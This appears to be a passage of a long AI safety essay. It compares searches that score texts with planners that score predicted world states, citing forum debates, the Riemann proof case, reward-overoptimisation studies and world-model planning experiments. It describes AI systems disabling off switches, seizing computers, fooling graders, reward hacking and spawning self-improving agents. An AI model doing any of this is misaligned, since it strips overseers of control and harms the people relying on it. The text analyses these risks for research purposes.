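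Byrnes applies this to an AI that makes paperclips and also has to let people switch it off. The AI would rate each plan on how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". Suppose a plan to disable the off switch gets 0.9 for paperclips and 0.1 for human control, while a plan that leaves the switch alone gets 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, the averages are 0.5 and 0.75, so the AI leaves the switch alone.

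The exact wording of the second idea matters, since an AI that only had to ensure that humans were in control in the end could take control from them now and return it later. "Remain in control" rules this out because it covers the whole period. A planner can therefore score later states without favouring resistance to shutdown, if it also gives enough weight to what happens before those states. Byrnes considers how an AI could reliably learn such an idea to be an important, unsolved question. He also accepts that an AI that cared only about paperclips would make more of them.

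One commenter objected that the distinction breaks down because states contain records of the past. In a world with a logbook that records every event as it happens, a preference about how events unfold is equivalent to a preference about what the logbook contains later. The commenter thought that the real world is full of such records and that nobody could alter all of them consistently without being noticed.

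In reply, Byrnes considered two extreme cases. If the AI can alter the logbook, it will, and it behaves like any other system that pursues a future state. If nobody can alter the logbook, the AI has to behave well throughout to get the right entries, and it is more helpful to say that its preference is about the events themselves. Byrnes granted that one can always translate a preference for telling the truth now into a preference about the future, but the result would be an unimaginably complicated ranking of arrangements of atoms.

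He suggested asking instead how much a preference leads to the behaviour people worry about. An AI that cares how the world will be in ten years would almost certainly seek power, whatever world it prefers. An AI that cares only about the next five seconds would seek it much less, and one that cares only about what it is doing now would not seem to pursue goals at all. This makes the second premise a matter of degree.

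In the email example, the company's archive corresponds to the logbook. Someone could restate the score for clarity as a preference that the archive contain a clear and accurate email next year. A planner with access to the archive could satisfy this preference by sending draft C and later replacing the stored copy. A program that reads each draft before it is sent gives no credit for changing the archive.

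Byrnes expects that inventing new technology or doing original alignment research will require an AI to reason from ends to means and set its own intermediate goals, so he does not conclude that AI should have no preferences about the future. If he is right, a developer who scores only texts may avoid the danger but end up with a system that cannot do the most valuable work.

### A list of plans that would work

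*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, by the forum writer Raemon, argues that a program can be unsafe even if all it does is write, although the third premise might suggest otherwise. The post is a partly fictional paraphrase of a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, and tries to explain a point that Yudkowsky had been making in a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

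Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Resources and power help with almost any difficult goal, so most of the plans that might work involve acquiring them. Most ways of acquiring them are also unfriendly to people. Wentworth explains this in terms of bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. It takes relatively few bits to describe a process that pursues goals effectively, but many to describe what humans value. If a plan had to get 20 independent yes-or-no questions about human values right, each with even odds, the share of plans that passed would be

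$$2^{-20} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

This argument doesn't assume that the AI is an agent. An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would draw its answer from the same list, so it would probably return a dangerous plan too. Wentworth thinks the hard part is finding a plan that cures cancer and isn't hostile to human values, whoever carries it out.

Raemon considers a researcher who intends to read the plans and reject the unfriendly ones. The researcher may not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly, and may have to read a huge number before finding a good one. Training the oracle to give only reasonable-looking plans might make matters worse, because some dangerous plans look reasonable. In the debate itself, Yudkowsky similarly thought that a plan powerful enough to save the world would not be significantly safer if people carried it out instead of the AI.

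Wentworth's list is less of a problem for the third premise than it first appears, because it ranks plans by whether they would work. That score depends on predicted states of the world, so the oracle is a world-state planner that prints its result, much like Karnofsky's "Google Maps AGI". A program that ranked the same plans by clear writing or correct citations would favour neither the ones that seek power nor the ones that cure cancer. The dialogue therefore shows a drawback of scoring texts alone, since the search can find a cure only if the score tracks what happens to patients.

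The argument also assumes that a search is equally likely to draw any possible plan. A language model trained on medical papers would mostly propose experiments and drug trials, and a search over its proposals would inherit this bias. The protection this gives depends on how far the search moves from what the model would normally write.

### Ngo's substitutions

Ngo replied by applying the same argument to nine versions of the task "cure cancer", including the original, and asking at which version the argument starts to work. The last column of the table adds what would determine whether an answer succeeds.

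| Task | Does Wentworth's argument work, according to Ngo? | What settles success |
|---|---|---|
| Win a chess game against a grandmaster | Clearly not | The board and the rules |
| Write a Shakespeare-level poem | Very likely not | Readers' opinions |
| Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Probably not | A check of the proof |
| Found a billion-dollar company, cure cancer, found a ten-trillion-dollar company, take over the USA or solve the alignment problem | He leaves this open | For most of them, what happens when someone tries |
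| Take over the galaxy | He concedes that it does | What happens when someone tries |

The argument has the same structure in every row, so some feature of the task must explain why it works in some rows and not in others. Ngo saw no reason to class curing cancer as dangerous merely because humans need a lot of agency to work on it. People are badly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why fairly simple programs beat them at chess. Perhaps a system with much less agency than a human could also do better than people at curing cancer.

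Several commenters answered that the dangerous tasks are the ones that involve the real world. One proposed that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the world. Chess is easy and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Starting a large company is hard and closely tied to the world. Ngo accepted the general idea but asked why the line should fall at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

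Another commenter attributed the safety of chess programs and theorem provers to their limited range of actions. A developer can restrict a chess program to legal moves and a theorem prover to steps of a proof, and can easily verify that neither set contains anything catastrophic. A general AI that knows about the outside world might suggest drugging the opponent if asked for ways to win at chess. The commenter considered a useful system safe if people can fully specify what they want in the world it models, or can verify that the actions it recommends have no disastrous effects. The developer also has to prevent a system that models a small world from inferring that a larger one exists.

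The commenters disagreed about the poem because its success depends on people. Manipulating critics into praising a mediocre poem might be easier than writing a great one. A poem can be scored on its own rhythm and imagery or on the praise that people are predicted to give it, so the same task can lead to either kind of search.

Some commenters went further and argued that even a chess system could be dangerous. If it were powerful enough and its only goal was to beat a grandmaster, it might gather computers to check its moves and protect its servers from anyone who wanted to switch them off. Ngo agreed that such a system would be dangerous, but said this was irrelevant to his question, which was how agentic the first AI that can do a given task has to be. A less agentic system could do the task very well, even if a highly agentic one might do it better. He hoped that early scientific systems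 would be much worse at taking over the world than at science.

#### Plans too large to write down

The longest reply challenged the idea that an oracle could hand over a complete plan at all. Reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write down in advance what to do in every case. A plan for a research programme with ten experiments in a row, each with ten possible results, would need to cover

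$$10^{10} = 10{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

sequences of results. It would also have to include the new theories that each surprising result might call for. A reasoner compresses such a plan, because it has to interpret only the results that actually occur.

The commenter concluded that an oracle faced with a hard real-world task has four possible outputs. It may report that it found no plan, or that it ran out of memory and time, in which case it is useless. It may output a plan that involves running another reasoner, which people then have to align. Or it may request continual observations and recommend one action at a time, usually without an explanation people can follow. This last option is model-predictive control with a person carrying out the first step. The commenter thought the word "oracle" would then only give people a false sense of safety.

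Others doubted that chess needs a reasoner at every move. They debated whether a perfect chess book could help a beginner defeat Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest players in history. One side thought a beginner would still calculate too slowly and blunder too often. The other thought a perfect book might add a hundred useful concepts to the ones players already have, which could make up for weaker calculation. The long comment also left open whether curing cancer requires real-time reasoning, since an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough.

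Search can be safer because the modeled world is small, as in a chess program, or because the score depends only on text, as with a proof checker. Neither applies to curing cancer, where the world model has to include patients and the score has to depend on what happens to them.

### A text predictor asked for paperclips

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the forum writer Veedrac tells a story about a system that seems to satisfy the third premise. The system is a very capable language model with no goals of its own. It learned to predict text, and further training made its answers helpful and truthful. It has no memory between requests and can do only about as much thinking as a person does in ten seconds.

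The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. The developer asks for a better way. This time the model replies with a short program that does three things:

1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks the model to write code that puts the idea into practice.
3. It runs all the code.

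The program is a simple agent with a goal. To write it, the model needed only the information that language models can write code and the ability to identify trying many ideas automatically as a good answer to the question. It did not need a goal of becoming an agent.

In one version of the story, the developer reads the program and decides not to run it, so nothing happens. Veedrac then imagines that the developer does run it. The program might crash or order far too many paperclips. In the worst case, one copy of the model writes code to track time and results because the copies are poorly coordinated. Other copies improve this code, until a growing network of programs spreads across the available computers and shuts down its less efficient branches. The result is an intelligence explosion in pursuit of paperclips, even though the model itself has not changed.

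Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from optimality, the model's ability to find very good answers, and that an agent is simply an effective tool. He thinks a good enough answer to a hard enough practical question will often be an agent.

The story shows that a system can learn to give effective plans without anyone scoring predicted states at run time, not that a score on text implicitly depends on future states. People judge answers to practical questions partly by whether they would work, so training on their judgements can teach a model which plans are effective. A search that scored only the answers' spelling would not favour the program over the advice to buy paperclips online.

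The risk also depends on the request. The model wrote an agent because the developer asked for a better way to achieve an outcome in the world. A request to make a paragraph clearer gives a model much less reason to write an agent.

The escalation is the most speculative part. Many short-lived copies would have to fix errors, find more computers and settle on common goals, and Veedrac describes how this could happen but gives no evidence that it would. The first step now looks more realistic, because many current agents run code written by a model before anyone has read it.

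### The Riemann hypothesis, proved

Ngo's third example is no longer hypothetical. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude.

Bostrom had already used the problem in a thought experiment about dangerous AI, as Williams recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In it, an AI told to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing material to do so. That AI chooses among actions in the world, and getting more computers raises its chance of finding a proof. A program that compares written proofs by their validity has the same mathematical task, but having more computers doesn't make a proof rank higher.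 So the system working on an isolated problem may not be isolated itself.

#### The system that found the proof

Claude needed more than one request to produce the proof. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, attributes the proof to judicious and patient prompting of an unreleased model. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

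Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives more detail on who contributed what. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, it suggested chaining $\sqrt{X}$ copies of one mathematical operation for a sum of length $X$, or a thousand copies for a sum of length one million. His timeline runs from an OpenAI result announced on 6 October to a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis on 16 November.

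The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day after its release. They confirmed four things:

- Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one, according to experts in Lean and number theory.
- The code compiles, which dozens of people reproduced.
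- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid, according to Lean's own kernel and several other checkers.

These checks score a text in the strict sense of the third premise. But a Lean file is also a program that could contain malicious code. The checkers therefore worked on an inert export of the proof, which such code could not reach. This ensured that the reviewers were judging a text and not carrying out an action.

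A search that rewards accepted proofs would also reward a false proof that exploited a bug in the checker. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that some people feared AI agents would look for such bugs instead of doing the mathematics. He has not seen an agent try this unless someone had explicitly asked it to. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, including one he wrote, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

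Claude, the model that wrote the proof, was much less isolated than the checkers. It is a general-purpose system with knowledge of computers, companies and people. Unlike a chess program, which cannot represent an attack on its opponent's computer, Claude could write the code for one. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) describes a model that can work unsupervised on someone's computer for weeks, and puts the size of the proof at 175,000 Lean files.

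#### What the case supports

The result supports Ngo's guess about the third version of his argument. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and no one has reported that it seized computers or turned against its users. Very strong mathematical ability evidently did not require the behaviour in Bostrom's thought experiment. The result also weakens the view that only a system that scores distant future states can do original research, since a proof checker does not score future states. Claude did have to choose intermediate goals, but these could all be steps in a mathematical argument.

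In an earlier attempt, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis. Claude could not, but the work led to a different new result. Claude offered to write this result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

It is harder to say why the work stayed within bounds. Supporters of the three premises can point to the score, which rewarded only a valid proof. Snider gives more credit to Claude's alignment training. He thinks the model could have persuaded Alpöge to choose an easier problem, or broken into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. He also expects that security procedures introduced after an earlier incident would have stopped a break-in. His main evidence that nothing like this happened is that no such incident made the news.

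A single success is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Testing them would require having the same model do the same amount of work under different scores, such as one that rewards a valid proof and another that rewards being the first to announce one. Under the second score, the model would have a reason to delay competitors as well as to find a proof. Alpöge's part in the work also makes the success harder to interpret. Ngo asked how agentic the first AI that can do a task would be, but here an expert chose the direction, so the AI did not have to work out the whole approach alone.

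Snider argues more broadly that superhuman research has arrived before broad autonomy in the real world, and that this order is fortunate for safety. One commenter on his post asked how research differs from such autonomy, apart from the absence of a robot body. This is a fair question about a system that works on a computer for weeks. The difference that matters for the three premises is what the work has to achieve, since someone can check a proof without letting it affect anything else.

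#### From proofs to AI research

Others read the proof as a warning. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls the Riemann hypothesis the result people most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods to generalise to anything one can definitely test, including the development of better AI. Häggström agrees that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research, and fears that AI may be able to start improving itself within months. Williams also considers the opposite possibility, that this kind of ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

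Yudkowsky's point shows that the three premises do not establish their conclusion. A search for better ways to train AI could score each candidate program by running it and testing the model it produces. If the tests contain only mathematics problems, the score gives no credit for resources or survival, and the search is the same kind of output search as one that tests sorting programs. Yet the winning program could produce a model that is far better at planning in the real world. The premises concern what a search favours, and they do not limit what its product can do once somebody uses it.

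The proof is even weaker evidence about Ngo's version in which an AI has to solve the alignment problem. Snider hopes that a system able to work through a proof of this size could do the same for the inner workings of neural networks. A commenter replied that this depends on how hard alignment is. The proof is excellent news if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, but if it is much harder, developers may have built a system that speeds up AI research and still be a long way from making its successors safe. Researchers also have no equivalent of the Lean kernel for alignment, so an AI could propose a solution that no one could confirm from the text alone.

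## What more search does in each case

The program that picked the clearest of three draft emails could also compare three thousand. A larger search gives better results as long as the score ranks the drafts correctly. If the score contains errors, a larger search also finds more drafts whose scores are too high, and the program may pick one of them. A planner has the same problem when its world model predicts incorrectly.

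### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose a candidate's score $S$ is its true quality $V$ plus an error $X$. Quality and error are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because they vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

Let $m_N$ be the average of the largest of $N$ standard normal draws. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winning score averages $\sqrt{2}\,m_N$. The winner's true quality averages half of that, or $m_N/\sqrt{2}$. With 100 candidates, $m_N$ is about 2.51, so the winner's true quality averages about 1.77.

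| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Winner's error | Quality if the score had no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

More search still helps in this example, since quality keeps rising. But the gap between score and quality grows just as fast, so a user who trusts the winning score will be more disappointed after a large search than a small one. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated the item's value.

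With a noisier score, errors make up more of the total. For normal distributions, the share of a high score that reflects quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If the standard deviation of the error is 2, this share is one fifth. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates then has an average score of 7.25, of which 1.45 is quality and 5.80 is error.

Very large errors are far more common under a heavy-tailed distribution than under a bell curve, and this can erase the gain from searching. Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ for any $t$ above 1. About one candidate in a thousand then has an error above 10, while the chance of a true quality above 10 is less than one in $10^{23}$. A score well above 10 therefore almost always belongs to an ordinary candidate with a huge error. The top-scoring candidate's expected quality is roughly 0.4 with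 1,000 candidates and only 0.04 with a million.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result by considering all candidates that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of these candidates falls back to the average for all candidates. If the tail of the errors shrinks faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, their average quality grows without limit.

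They also looked at the scores that two real reward models (networks trained to predict human preferences) gave to thousands of sampled texts. Most of the distributions looked like bell curves, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, which matters because independent errors can at worst erase the gain from searching. The winner can be worse on average than a randomly picked candidate only if the score overrates bad candidates in particular.

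### More candidates against an imperfect scorer

Measuring this effect requires the true quality of thousands of answers, and human judges are too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a reward model of six billion parameters, which they treated as the truth and called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, used a proxy to pick the best of $n$ answers, and had the gold model grade the winner. As $n$ grew, the gold reward rose and then fell, following

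$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection moves the answers from what the model would normally write. It grows slowly, from 1.9 at $n = 100$ to 3.2 at $n = 60{,}000$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.00 when $n$ is about 150 and falls to 0.66 at $n = 60{,}000$. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold reward fell less as $n$ grew.

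Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. If the proxy's only error had been independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would have kept rising indefinitely.

A good average accuracy doesn't prevent this. Imagine a scorer that is off by 10 points on one answer in 10,000 and exactly right on all the others. Its mean squared error is only

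$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 10^2 = 0.01$$

If one answer in 10,000 is overrated, a search over ten answers will include an overrated one about once in a thousand searches. A search over 10,000 will include at least one 63 per cent of the time, and it will probably win. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them*, measure a scorer by its average error and prove that best-of-N can get worse once $N$ passes a critical value. They also give a more cautious selection rule whose guarantee does not weaken as $N$ grows.

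The true reward does not always decline as $n$ grows. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under fairly general conditions it changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call it "reward hacking" when the true reward falls while the score keeps rising.

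In one of their experiments, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the scorer wrong only about the 5 per cent that it ranked highest. That is enough to cause trouble quickly, because the winner of a search over 50 responses comes from the top 5 per cent about 92 per cent of the time:

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

With about 50 or more responses, a rule that sometimes skipped the top-scoring response earned 10 per cent more true reward than always taking it. Choosing how often to skip it requires a sample of true scores. Khalaf and colleagues also trained small proxy models and had them score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Several runs showed the same rise and fall.

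Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline by checking whether answers were correct, rather than by scoring them with a second model. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and used a reward model to choose among them. They also tried penalizing unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtracted its prediction error from each answer's score. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

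| Questions | Reward model, best result at any N | Reward model, N = 512 | With penalty, best result at any N | With penalty, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On the mixed reasoning questions, the larger search was only a tenth as accurate as a smaller one. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1 per cent at $N = 512$, so using the reward model on these questions was worse than not using it. Yu and colleagues had trained the penalty only on school arithmetic, yet it helped on all three sets.

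More training data for the scorer raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that any value of $N$ could reach grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 and $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. Their theory treats the problem as picking the largest of many normal draws with limited information about which is larger, and it gives an upper bound on the gain:

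$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the allowed distance from the model's normal output (the square of Gao and colleagues' $d$), $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, and $p$ is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, only more comparisons, not a harder search, can raise the bound.

Running a checker more often has a similar limit, because repeated checks average out random mistakes but leave consistent ones. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), in which models ranked 128 of their own answers, estimates that with enough computation, consistent bias would make up 91 to 99 per cent of the remaining ranking error. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports that drawing more samples also stops improving the selected answer on questions without a reliable checker.

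A more detailed check can postpone this. *FineVerify* (2026) splits a research question into smaller ones and looks for evidence on each. On one web-research benchmark, its accuracy rose from 49.5 per cent with one attempt to 70.0 per cent with 16 and was still rising, while simpler ways of choosing among the same attempts had begun to stall. Sixteen attempts is still few compared with the thousands in the reward-model experiments.

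### More planning with a learned world model

MuZero's results in Go show that searching much longer with a learned model can keep improving play. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about a tenth of a second per move, then gave it up to ten seconds per move after training. At every setting it played as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the actual rules. The hundredfold increase in search time therefore did not expose any errors in the learned model that mattered for winning.

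In Atari games, extra search helped much less. Scores rose slightly with the number of simulations and levelled off at around 100. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari models may have been less accurate. The policy network had also learned much of what earlier searches found, and it played well with a single simulation, which amounts to no search.

Hamrick and colleagues found that looking only two steps ahead during training worked surprisingly well, even in Go on a small board. They also note that earlier studies disagree about longer forecasts. In some settings errors build up and performance drops, while in others performance keeps improving as forecasts get longer.

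In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found planners that got worse the longer they searched, which is a more serious failure than levelling off. They tested released world models that, like V-JEPA 2-AC, predict image features and plan towards a picture of the goal. In a task called Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner uses the cross-entropy method, with 300 action sequences in each iteration. They ran the plan from every iteration in a simulator, from the same starting point.

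| Iterations | Problems solved in the Wall task |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted cost kept falling, but by iteration 30 the planner was failing 52 per cent of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. Whenever the two plans could be compared, the world model scored the failing plan better than the successful one.

Tian and colleagues traced the fault to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent. Its error on ordinary test data looked normal, but the planner chose oversized actions that the model predicted would end at the goal. In one example, the agent finished on the wrong side of the wall. Retraining on corrected positions raised success from 39 to 82 per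 cent.

When two candidates differed in predicted cost, about 85 per cent of that difference was also a difference in true cost at iteration 10, and 44 per cent was at iteration 20. In the calculation with normal errors, this share stays at one half however many candidates there are, because each is a fresh draw from the same distribution. The cross-entropy method draws each batch around the best-scoring candidates from the previous one. If those candidates scored well because of a flaw in the model, the next batch contains more sequences that exploit it. Best-of-N doesn't use earlier results to guide sampling, so it needs a huge $N$ to reach outputs as unusual as those the planner can reach in a few rounds.

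MuZero's learned policy keeps its search close to familiar moves, which probably helps to explain why its results levelled off instead of falling.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved earlier in the search. The other six lost at most 8 per cent, and two of them lost none. Such losses are therefore common but depend on the model and task.

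On Wall, the predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones about as well as chance, because the planner had minimised that cost for both. Keeping every action within the range of the training data reduced the losses on Wall from 52 to 37 per cent. In a cube-moving task, losses stayed at 16 per cent, as the planner combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. A better remedy was to use a second network to infer which actions would produce the predicted states, and to penalise plans whose actions did not match. This raised success on Wall to 76 per cent.

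### Which failure does more harm

An output search that exploits errors in its scorer returns a bad text with a high score, while a planner that exploits errors in its world model returns an action that won't have the predicted result. The two failures are statistically very similar, but their consequences differ once someone acts on the selected text or action.

A single mistake usually does more immediate harm when the search chooses an action than when it chooses text. A user can check the answer to an arithmetic question before using it, but an action based on a wrong forecast changes the world before anyone learns of the error. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from its camera. The model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and the robot may be unable to stop by the time the obstacle comes into view.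 Text can do harm just as immediately when software executes it automatically, as with a script that deletes files.

A failed action is easier to notice than a wrong answer. The next camera image shows that the robot isn't where the model predicted, and the robot can plan again. In the Wall task, under the developers' settings, which stop each search after ten iterations, the first plan solved 54 per cent of problems and a second plan brought the total to 88 per cent, though replanning cannot undo a collision. A persuasive but wrong medical answer produces no such signal, and a patient may rely on it for years.

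The comparison changes for goal-directed risk, because a planner that predicts badly is also bad at bringing about the outcomes it plans for. If it wrongly predicts that an action will disable its off switch, the switch still works afterwards. The delivery robot that disabled its switch when it planned six hours ahead had an accurate world model. It correctly predicted the result of its plan, but it chose a plan with an unwanted result because its score counted only parcels.

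Better forecasts therefore make accidents less likely, but they also make a planner with the wrong goal more effective at reaching it. The corrected training data that doubled success on Wall would also have doubled success if the goal image had shown a place where nobody wanted the agent to go.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical argument about this second kind of error in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an AI that acts in a complex environment and pursues a fixed, outcome-based objective that only approximates what people want. They state conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI provably tends to bring about a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the AI's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

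This supports a qualified version of the claim that risk depends on what is scored. When the objective is about outcomes, the amount of search can determine whether a system is useful or disastrous. The result doesn't cover scores that depend only on a text. For those, the corresponding failure in the experiments was a wrong answer.

### Turner's case against maximising evaluations

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that the problem comes from a common design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, so they train the actor to find plans that the grader expects to produce many diamonds. An actor that fully adopts this aim looks for high grades. The plan with the highest grade probably fools the grader, so the actor has an incentive to find it. Turner concludes that such an AI is aligned with evaluations of diamonds,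 which he considers very different from diamonds themselves.

The actor doesn't need to tamper with the grader physically. Even if the grade were how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan after thinking about it for a while, the actor would still search for plans that would fool him. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that developers will not manage to train a grader secure against such an actor. He also sees the design as wasteful, since one part of the system works to deceive another, which has to work to defend itself.

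Turner's alternative is an AI that cares about the outcome itself. He imagines a mother who can choose what her son will value. If the boy wants her to judge that he is working hard, he has a reason to deceive her. If he values hard work itself, he may notice that his friends' talk about video games will distract him in class, and walk away. He still makes and compares plans in this case, but a high rating is only a side effect of his thinking. Turner adds that sensible agents consider only a few of the possible plans.

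Turner allows some exceptions. When few actions are possible, few inputs could produce a wrong grade. A grader that approves only one plan, which its developers wrote out in full, is also safe, but a search that uses it cannot find anything new. The Go results fit the first exception, since a player can place a stone on at most 361 points.

One commenter accepted much of the argument about graders but replied that considering only two or three plans does not by itself make an AI safer. For the AI to be capable, the process that generates those plans must select very strongly for ones that work. If it selects for something slightly different from what people want, all of the plans may be bad.

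Earlier selection can produce a large error even when the final search is small. In the calculation with normal errors, picking the best of three candidates adds only about 0.6 to the expected error. But if training has taught the generator to propose the kind of plan that would have won a search among 1,000, each of the three has an expected error of 2.29 before the final choice. Turner mainly criticises what the AI researcher Beren Millidge calls direct optimisers, which search afresh for each problem, whereas the commenter's point also covers earlier selection.

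The commenter doubted that caring about outcomes directly avoids the difficulty. While training an AI to value diamonds, developers might accidentally reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, or teach the AI to value pretty, transparent stones. The AI could then fill the universe with clear quartz. Turner answered that an agent's values don't have to be perfect, because the agent is not searching for mistakes in them, just as a person can love their mother without an exact definition of love. The commenter thought a wrong value would still direct all of the agent's planning towards the wrong result.

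The planner in the Wall task is a small example of the first half of Turner's argument. It has no motives, but maximising a predicted score still led it to plans that the model overrated. There is no comparable test of the second half, that an agent with directly held values would avoid this. The same experiments are also evidence against abandoning graders altogether, since six of the 13 planners lost few or no problems and a simple check recovered much of the loss in others.

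### Varying the object and the amount together

No published study appears to vary both what a search scores and how much it searches while measuring unwanted steering. The best-of-N experiments increase the amount of search when texts are scored, and Tian and colleagues increase it when predicted states are scored, but their tasks and measures are too different to compare. The WebDreamer paper tests a web agent without its forecasts and, separately, with extended forecasts, but it does not combine the two changes and counts only completed tasks. Marklund and colleagues connect capability with an objective about outcomes, but their argument is only theoretical.

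A suitable experiment could use a simulated company network in which an AI has to keep a website running. The network would contain a shutdown script that an operator sometimes runs and spare servers the AI has no permission to use. A language model would write 1,000 plans for each of 400 versions of the task, and the researchers would run every plan in a copy of the network to learn its real effects.

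Each scorer would then choose from the same plans, with $N$ set to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000:

- A text scorer rates each plan for clarity and correct commands.
- A second text scorer has learned from past results which plans tend to work.
- A planner scores each plan by the website's predicted running time over the next hour.
- Another planner does the same over the next month.
- A third uses the one-month horizon with a world model that leaves out the shutdown script.

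Before the comparison, the researchers would have to adjust the scorers so that they predict about equally well whether a plan keeps the website running for the first hour. Otherwise, differences in their results might reflect only differences in accuracy. The researchers would record how often the winning plan disables the shutdown script or takes over spare servers, and how often its forecast turns out to be false.

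Suppose 1 per cent of the plans disable the script. If clarity has nothing to do with the script, the first text scorer should choose such a plan about 1 per cent of the time at every $N$, or in about four of the 400 tasks. If disabling the script always gives the highest predicted running time, the planner with the one-month horizon should choose such a plan with probability

$$1 - 0.99^N$$

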